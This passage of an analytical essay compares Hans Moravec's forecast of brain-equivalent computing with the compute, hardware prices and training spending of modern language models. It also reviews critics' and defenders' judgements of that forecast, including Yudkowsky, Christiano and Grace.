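| Model | Active parameters | FLOP/s at 20 tokens a second | Share of the 1998 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot, 2025) | 32 billion of 1 trillion | 1.3 × 10^12 | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion of 671 billion | 1.5 × 10^12 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta, 2024) | all 405 billion | 1.6 × 10^13 | 16% |
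| A model that needs the full target | 2.5 trillion | 10^14 | 100% |

Readers can use the last row to compare any later model with the target. For example, a late-2026 model with 100 billion active parameters would need 4% of the target, and only a model with 2.5 trillion active parameters would need all of it.

These figures are higher for long texts because, besides using its weights, a model compares each new token with the tokens before it. In a standard design, the comparisons add about 4 × layers × width × length operations per token, where the width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. Llama 3.1 has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. After about 98,000 tokens, the length of a novel, the comparisons take as much computing as the weights do, which doubles the total for each new token. Many newer models use forms of comparison that need less computing.

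Hidden reasoning can increase the computation needed far more. Many models now write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and users see little or none of it. Suppose DeepSeek-V3 wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning and then a 500-token answer. To finish in 25 seconds, it would have to write 420 tokens a second, which takes 3.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s, or 31% of the 1998 target. At 20 tokens a second, the same answer would take nearly nine minutes.

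People also run many copies of a model at once to share a job. About 67 copies of DeepSeek-V3, each writing 20 tokens a second, would together use as much computing power as the 1998 target. According to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's upper-bound estimate is that the world's hardware could soon support nearly 2 billion AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) if they run on cheap models.

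Counting operations also leaves out the time a chip spends waiting for memory. Epoch AI now has an index of inference performance that accounts for memory and the links between chips. By that index, the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

The models need less computing than Moravec estimated for the brain, mostly because they have fewer connections. Carlsmith estimates that the brain has at least 10^14 synapses, each receiving up to one signal a second. A language model with 10^14 active parameters that processed one token a second would need 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, twice Moravec's 1998 target. DeepSeek-V3 uses each active parameter 20 times a second, but it has only 1/2,700 as many active parameters as the brain has synapses.

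A model that answers a lawyer's or a programmer's question does a job that occupies much of a person's attention, using a few per cent of the computing Moravec expected. This could mean that his 1998 target is too high for such work, as Drexler had argued from speech recognition and translation. But Moravec's figure was for a robot that also sees, moves and keeps learning, and nobody has shown that 10^12 FLOP/s is enough for that.

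### What companies paid

Moravec wrote in 1998 that "AI research must wait for the power to become more affordable." He expected the wait to last until a brain's worth of computing cost about $1,000, because he guessed that building humanlike AI sooner would cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars.

The guess about cost was good, but companies did not wait for the price to fall. The most expensive training run of a decade ago cost less than a million dollars, according to Poleg's chart. The record has risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions. Those estimates include only energy and a share of the hardware's cost, based on how much of its working life the run used. Owning the hardware costs far more. Amazon's New Carlisle data centre in Indiana, which serves the AI company Anthropic, cost $35 billion and has the computing power of about 700,000 of Nvidia's H100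 chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives a similar price, $32 billion, for OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, which will have more than 250 times the computing power of the machine that trained GPT-4.

These prices allow a direct comparison with Moravec's $1,000. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits, ten times the 1998 target, so New Carlisle's hardware is equal to about 7 million brains. Its price per brain is:

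$35 billion / 7 million = $5,000

The $5,000 includes the building, cooling and power supply as well as the chips. Moravec's $1,000 is about $2,000 in today's money, so the price per brain-equivalent was still more than twice his threshold when Amazon bought 7 million brains' worth of computing at once.

Moravec had compared the price of one machine with the wages of one worker. That makes sense for a robot, which can be in only one place, but a trained model can serve any number of customers. If training costs $300 million and 100 million people use the model, each user's share is $3. Moravec used the same reasoning in his description of the factory, where copying was meant to spread the cost of learning over many robots. He did not apply it to the question of who would pay for research before brain-sized machines became cheap.

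Companies could scale up language models in steps, without risking hundreds of millions of dollars on an untested idea. Training GPT-1 took about as many operations as a brain performs in two days, by Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, and each larger model worked well enough to justify the next. Companies found programs worth paying for long before they matched a person, whereas Moravec had pictured a buyer who had to pay for a brain-equivalent computer before seeing any result.

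The largest site in August 2024 was a Google data centre with the computing power of 80,000 H100s, and the record has doubled about every seven months since, according to Epoch AI. The current record holder, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s and does about 1.5 × 10^21 operations per second at peak speed, 15 million times the 1998 target. By comparison, Moravec's factory computer was to be 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* forecasts that Meta's Hyperion site will reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028.

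Spending on computing has risen at a similar pace. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These totals include the cost of running models for customers, so they overstate spending on training.

### How much came from cheaper chips

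Moravec's forecast relied on computing getting cheaper while budgets stayed modest. Since 2020 the training compute of the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI, and training costs have grown 3.5-fold. Since 2023, AI chips have delivered 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year. The periods differ, but the figures fit together well:

3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

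Spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth and cheaper chips for about a quarter. These shares are based on the logarithms of the two growth rates, because the rates multiply.

Spending accounts for a smaller share of the growth in an older estimate from Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. Training costs there grow only 2.4-fold a year, which would explain a little more than half of a fivefold annual rise in compute. The remaining factor of about 2.1 a year is more than cheaper chips alone can explain. Developers may also have used lower-precision numbers or kept their chips busier, or one of the estimates may be off. Poleg's tenfold rise since GPT-4 works out at about twofold a year, which is also more consistent with the lower share. With either share, spending contributed more to the growth in compute than cheaper chips did.

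The extra money paid for more chips and longer training runs. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. It expects runs of more than about nine months to be a poor use of money, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. On the current trend, the largest runs will reach that length around 2027. Even if GPT-6 Astra's training had lasted nine months, its hardware would have had to sustain about 4 × 10^19 operations per second, 400,000 times the 1998 target.

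If a developer had kept spending what GPT-3 cost in 2020, and computing per dollar had grown by 49% a year, its training compute would have increased elevenfold by 2026, to about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOPs. That is roughly the level that GPT-3.5 reached in 2022. The same budget would have bought GPT-4's training compute around 2031 and GPT-6 Astra's around 2040. Higher spending thus brought a training run of GPT-6 Astra's size forward by about 14 years. Even a forecaster who knew chip prices perfectly could not have predicted this from those prices alone.

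Spending cannot keep growing like this indefinitely. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they take up a rising share of that capacity. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Once budgets level off, training compute will depend much more on the price of chips, as Moravec assumed it would.

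### The falling price of a given ability

The price of having a model do a particular task has fallen much faster than the price of chips. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that price has fallen by an average of 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) describes this as six times faster than the fall in the price of computing. The comparison is between logarithms, since a 1.53-fold yearly improvement compounded six times gives about 13-fold.

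One of their examples is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in doctoral-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same for $0.0004 a question, a roughly 725-fold fall according to *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026). This is far faster than the typical 13-fold a year, which would be less than 50-fold over 18 months. But if chips alone had improved, at 49% a year, the same score would still cost about $0.16 a question.

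Other estimates differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI found in an earlier analysis that the price of reaching a given score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. The price of matching GPT-4's performance on doctoral-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The analysis used the price per token, which doesn't account for the extra tokens that reasoning models generate. Gundlach and colleagues instead multiplied prices by the number of tokens each model used to complete a test. They found that the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year from April 2024 to October 2025.

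Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of better methods from the effects of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Anyone with suitable hardware can offer an open-weight model to customers, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. They therefore took the price trend for open-weight models alone and divided it by the fall in hardware prices to get their estimate of a threefold yearly gain from better methods. Rates of price decline varied widely around the averages. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. They had only 21 prices for a test of software engineering, too few to rule out no progress.

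Moravec expected AI to improve as $1,000 bought more computing, so a new ability would arrive when the hardware for it became cheap. Language models have instead mostly acquired new abilities on the most expensive hardware in the world, and the price of each ability has then fallen sharply within a year or two. Customers have not necessarily saved money, because they keep moving to better models that write longer chains of reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues found that running a complete test on a typical new model cost at least as much as before, and that the software engineering test cost thousands of dollars for some models.

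## Published judgements of the forecast

Nearly everyone who has revisited Moravec's forecast agrees that he came close on the hardware. They disagree about how cheap a brain-equivalent computer has to be before it matters, and about what one can infer about AI from the hardware date.

### What a replacement worker is worth

*Early retirement*, a Foresight Institute post from around 2009, estimated the cost of brain-equivalent computing on Nvidia's Tesla GPUs. Its author took Moravec's 10^14 operations per second as a reasonable upper bound and guessed that a tenth of that might be enough. A trillion operations per second cost about $2,500, including the rest of the system, so a brain-equivalent computer would cost between $25,000 and $250,000. The author expected this to fall to a few thousand dollars at most by 2020. That was cautious for the lower speed, since by 2013 six of AMD's $149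 graphics cards had enough peak speed and cost less than $900 in total, excluding the rest of the computer.

In 2015 Grace worked out what a brain-equivalent computer would cost to run by the hour. AI Impacts had estimated that each FLOP/s cost about 10^-13 dollars an hour. With Moravec's figure converted by the MIPS formula, this gives:

3 × 10^13 × $10^-13 = $3 an hour

The purchase price gives nearly the same answer. At $3 per billion FLOP/s, which was within a factor of three of Moravec's extended curve, the machine would cost $90,000, or $3.40 an hour over three years of continuous use. That estimate may have been too high, since at the peak speed of AMD's 2013 cards the hardware would cost about $2,500, or less than ten cents an hour.

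At $3 an hour, a machine that could do a person's job would have been a bargain. Yet Moravec's curve did not reach a brain for $1,000 until around 2020, and Grace traced the difference to the price he had chosen. Suppose a computer lasts three years and does work that would otherwise cost $50 an hour. If it works around the clock, it saves its owner:

3 × 365 × 24 × $50 ≈ $1.3 million

An employer could therefore pay about $1 million for the machine and still save money. If it worked only 40 hours a week, the saving would be only $312,000. Even then, a $1,000 machine would cost 16 cents an hour, about 1/300 of the wage. Moravec had written that humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than humans, and by that test a $1,000 limit is far too strict.

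A threshold of $1 million is a thousand times higher, which is worth about ten doublings. How many years that saves depends on the pace of price-performance:

| Pace of price-performance | Years between a $1 million brain and a $1,000 brain |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 12 months (Moravec, late 1990s) | 10 |
| Tenfold every 4 years (Grace) | 12 |
| Doubling every 18 months (Moravec, 1980s) | 15 |
| Doubling every 1.7 years (AI chips since 2023) | 17 |
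| Doubling every 2.46 years (GPUs, 2006–2021) | 25 |

At Grace's pace, the date moves from about 2020 to about 2008. The Tesla prices suggest that this is roughly right, since $250,000 bought Moravec's full 10^14 operations per second around 2009. That price is less than the machine would have been worth even if it worked only 40 hours a week.

No such machine appeared, because nobody had a program to run on it. Grace wrote that if Moravec's brain estimate and the prices were right, and hardware mattered much more than software, "we would already be in the robot revolution". That revolution had not happened and the prices were not far off, so either the brain estimate was wrong, or hardware did not matter much more than software, or both.

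Moravec's $1,000 figure has a defence, though not the one he gave. A finished worker is worth a million dollars to an employer, but researchers who have no working program need computers for years of trial and error, and they have to pay for them before they have anything to sell. His history of AI laboratories, with their shrinking budgets per machine, is an argument for a low price for research computers. It does not point to $1,000 in particular, however, and in his reply to Hanson he allotted each researcher a $100,000 workstation.

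Grace also took higher estimates of the brain's computing power and calculated when the price of hardware to match each would fall to $100 an hour, the price of a well-paid person. The table compares her results with the average price of AI chips at the end of 2025, calculated at peak 16-bit speed and spread over three years of continuous use. The chip price excludes electricity and the rest of the server.

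| Brain figure (FLOP/s) | Hourly cost in 2015 (Grace) | Hourly cost at the end of 2025 | $100 an hour by Grace's trend | $100 an hour from 2025 prices, halving every 1.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^13 (Moravec) | $3 | 1 cent | about 2009 | passed |
| 10^16 (Kurzweil) | $1,000 | $4 | 2019 | passed |
| 10^18 (single neurons) | $100,000 | $420 | 2027 | 2029 |
| 10^22 (electrical detail) | $1 billion | $4.2 million | 2043 | 2052 |
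| 10^25 (cell chemistry) | $1 trillion | $4.2 billion | 2055 | 2069 |

Grace hoped that such dates could eventually be used to test how much hardware matters. If human-level hardware arrived and nothing happened, that would rule out the idea that hardware was nearly all that mattered. Even 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's main range, now costs about $42 an hour. But language models became capable as the price fell to that level, so the condition that nothing happened was not met. The test works better for Moravec's own figure, because the price of that much computing fell below $100 an hour more than a decade before GPT-3.

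### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher best known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, made Moravec his opening example in 2021, when he attacked Cotra's use of brain-based estimates. He wrote the criticism as a dialogue. An imaginary Moravec announces in 1988 that strong AI will arrive around 2010, because supercomputers will then reach 10^13 operations per second. He adds that even two tenfold errors in the same direction would shift the date by only seven years. (That holds if computing doubles about once a year. At the 18 months implied by the real 1988 forecast, the shift is ten years.)

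Yudkowsky argued that the date of AI depends on three things, and that Moravec had a graph of only the first. The first is computing power, which grows at a pace anyone can plot. The second is knowledge of how to build AI, which also grows, but nobody has a good measure of it. The third is how much computing power it takes to build AI at each level of knowledge, and Yudkowsky thought people know almost nothing about this. Being wrong about either the second or third is enough to ruin the forecast, even if the graph is good.

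He illustrated this with a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world will end, because nobody knows the current minimum.

Yudkowsky also expected that a builder who understood intelligence well could match the brain with fewer operations than the brain uses. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain can complete only about a hundred steps in sequence in the time it takes to recognise something, and it compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once. A fast processor can do a thousand parallel steps one after another, but a thousand slow processors cannot always speed up a job in which each step needs the result of the last. A well-designed machine could therefore need less computing than the brain, though people who understand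 little about intelligence may need far more.

Language models support him on both points. DeepSeek-V3 answers questions at a normal writing speed with 1 or 2% of the computing power in the 1998 target, while the largest training runs have used thousands of times the computing of a human lifetime. A forecaster in 1988 could not have worked out either number by scaling up from the retina.

Yudkowsky's final argument was that the same reasoning would apply equally to energy. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would forecast that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Computers and brains differ in how they use both energy and operations, so he saw no reason to trust a comparison of operations more than a comparison of energy.

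This seems to go too far. Engineers could supply 20 watts long before there were computers, and more watts did not make machines better at thinking. More operations did make them better at chess, as Moravec had pointed out, and later at predicting text. Because performance has risen with the number of operations for decades, that number is a better guide than wattage, though it still does not show how many operations will be enough.

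### What Moravec wrote about 2010

Many people now believe that Moravec forecast AI by 2010, though Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on his having done so. *Hans Moravec*, a wiki page that carries the blogger Scott Alexander's summary of the dispute, repeats that he "predicted human-level AI by 2010". AGIRecord's *Hans Moravec*, an entry on a website that scores old AI predictions, gives 2010 as the predicted arrival date and marks the forecast as wrong. It also attributes to *Mind Children* a confident sentence about computers with humanlike abilities around 2010.

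The sentence in *Mind Children* that gives the dates is conditional on the rate of improvement. It says that "the 10 teraops required for a humanlike computer" (10 trillion operations per second) would be available before 2010 for $10 million and by 2030 for $1,000. Both dates are for a computer. For machines as capable as people, the book's phrases point to 40 or 50 years from 1988, or 2028 or 2038. Readers still dispute whether the 40 years refers to the hardware or to the whole machine, but neither reading gives 2010 as the date for such machines.

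Moravec gave 2040 as the date for robots of human-level intelligence in two other places, Platt's interview with him, *Superhumanism* (1995), and *Rise of the Robots*. He expected that by 2010 a robot would have mental abilities like a lizard's and be able to vacuum and deliver packages.

In the discussion that followed his dialogue, Yudkowsky suggested that Moravec might have revised a failing forecast in 1998, after ten more years had passed. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, answered that the 2010 reading was uncharitable and probably a mistake. He took the surrounding text to mean that Moravec expected large effects from AI between 2010 and 2030, with wide error bars. The dates support Christiano, since the 1988 sentence that gives 2010 also gives 2030, and the 2040 date was in print by 1995.

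The misreading would be more accurate as a description of Moravec's views in the late 1970s, when he still hoped for an AI supercomputer in about twenty years. By his own account, he had given up that hope before he published the book.

Gwern went further than Christiano and argued that Moravec had forecast only the hardware. In his view, serious research starts only after cheap computing is available, much as deep learning took some years to develop after suitable GPUs went on sale. The abstract of the 1998 paper supports this in part, since it predicts only that "the required hardware will be available in cheap machines in the 2020s". Yet in the same abstract Moravec wrote that AI tends to improve as fast as researchers get faster hardware. He left a gap of a decade or two between the cheap computer and the humanlike robot, but he plainly thought that the first would lead to the second.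 Treating the forecast as one about hardware alone protects it from Yudkowsky's criticism, but leaves out the link between hardware and AI, which was most of what made the forecast interesting.

Moravec's date for humanlike robots was 50 years away in 1988, 45 in 1995 and 41 in 1999, so it came closer as the years passed, as the date in a real forecast should. This also counts against a common suspicion about such forecasts, which Yudkowsky cites as "Platt's law", that people always put human-level AI about thirty years away.

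Critics who praised the hardware half of the forecast have also been a little unfair to it. Yudkowsky wrote that Moravec was almost exactly right about the supercomputer date, because the actual year was 2008. But supercomputers had passed the 1988 target by 2002, and one had done so within Moravec's price by 2003. The fastest supercomputer of 2008 exceeded the target a hundredfold.

### Judgements since language models became capable

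Later judgements are mostly more favourable. *La sorprendente predicción de Hans Moravec sobre la inteligencia artificial* (Handley, 2026) says the 1988 forecast once seemed impossible and is now back in the debate about humanity's future. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* calls the forecast of 10 trillion operations per second for $1,000 "remarkably accurate". According to Huxiu, Gwern at first thought Moravec's reasoning was a little like numerology, and was persuaded only later.

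AGIRecord's entry is the main sceptical judgement among these, but it accepts that the hardware extrapolation held and faults Moravec only because no machine of 2010 had general human abilities. He had not forecast such a machine for that year, so the criticism amounts to the general point that hardware does not guarantee ability, which Yudkowsky had made more carefully.

Gwern's page also includes questions that an AI model, GPT-5.5 Pro, drafted for the interview. One is which part of the forecast was right and which part was right by accident. Another is based on the observation that Moravec estimated the cost of the computing needed to run a brain, whereas developers now spend huge amounts on training so that the finished model is cheap to run.

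When a visitor brought up his foresight in April 2026, Moravec declined the credit and attributed it partly to luck. His explanation has some merit, because only graphics processors, which people bought for games, came close to his curve, and they happened to suit the neural networks he had dismissed. If programmers had built AI from hand-designed modules, as he expected, the hardware that met his 1988 price target would have been much less useful for it.

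Moravec told the visitor that neural networks had looked to him like a cargo cult, in which people copy the outward form of something they do not understand and expect it to work. Huxiu notes that others had made a similar objection to his own forecast, since he too proposed to match the brain without knowing how it worked. The article concludes that he was right that AI needs vast computing power but wrong about what would use it.

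One of Moravec's later defenders says he and others with similar views foresaw that progress would smoothly follow the price of computing and that AI would come from reverse-engineering the brain. The first claim is fair as far as hardware goes, but the second does not fit Moravec's own account of the modules he expected.

### Computing, methods or money

A correct hardware date is weak evidence for Moravec's theory that progress in AI depends on computing power. He derived the date from computer prices and an estimate of the brain's computing power, so it would have been the same even if McCarthy had been right that AI needed only better ideas. Testing the theory requires examining whether AI improved when computing did, and whether AI could have improved without more computing power.

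On the second point, the evidence supports Moravec over McCarthy, who believed that a 1960s mainframe running a million instructions per second was enough for human-level intelligence. That speed is one ten-millionth of Moravec's 1988 target. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 1.5 million times as many operations per second as that mainframe could do, and nobody has come close to matching its abilities on so small a machine. A program that would prove McCarthy right might still exist, but nobody has found one in sixty years of looking.

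Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written on the economics of AI, argued in reply to Yudkowsky that if computing and researchers both contribute to progress in AI, growth in computing should explain most of it. Over the history of the field, computing grew by many factors of ten, while the number of researchers grew by only a few. More computing also makes researchers more productive, because they can run more experiments and try methods that would be useless on slow machines.

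Another participant in the debate objected that the field would have kept accumulating ideas and improving its methods every year even if nobody new had joined. Shulman's comparison therefore shows that computing grew faster than the workforce, but not how much the accumulated ideas contributed.

Christiano measured the gains from better methods and better hardware directly in chess, by comparing Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer championship, with a modern program. With modern methods, someone could have won that championship on about a fiftieth of the computing budget. With modern hardware and the old methods, winning would have cost less than a thousandth as much. Methods therefore contributed about 5.6 doublings and hardware at least 10, so hardware accounts for nearly two thirds of the combined gain, or more.

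The result changes if the goal is to play as well as the programs of 2015. The old methods gain too little from extra computing to reach that level with any realistic amount of it, so better methods appear to have contributed more than faster machines. Moravec's chess curve, which plotted playing strength against computer speed, could not separate the two contributions because programmers kept improving their programs as the machines got faster.

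Yudkowsky proposed similar tests for newer AI. If methods improve as slowly as Cotra assumed, a developer using only the techniques of 2006 should be able to play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the computing of AlphaGo, the program that beat leading professionals in 2016. Similarly, a developer using nothing invented after 2017 should be able to match GPT-2 with only about twice its computing. He thought both conclusions absurd. Cotra's defenders could answer that her rate was an average and that some abilities depend on a single new idea. But the later estimates of a threefold gain a year from better methods support his view, at least for language models.

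Increased spending is an even bigger problem for Moravec's theory. The theory ties progress to what ordinary researchers can afford, but companies broke that link when they began to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run. If budgets had stayed at GPT-3's level, falling chip prices alone would not have made GPT-4's training affordable until about 2031. The date at which AI became capable therefore depended a good deal on a decision to spend more, which his curve does not include.

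His defenders could reply that the companies only bought early the computing power that everyone would have had later, so computing would still be the cause. Christiano wrote that the theory, taken literally, suggests that a trillion dollars of computing shared among 10,000 researchers in 2010 would soon have led to human-level AI. Each researcher would have had $100 million of computing, roughly the price of a Roadrunner supercomputer. He found this a bit less plausible than the rest of Moravec's view, but still possible. It depends on whether those researchers would have turned to large neural networks sooner, and in 2010 most of the field, like Moravec, did not take such networks seriously.
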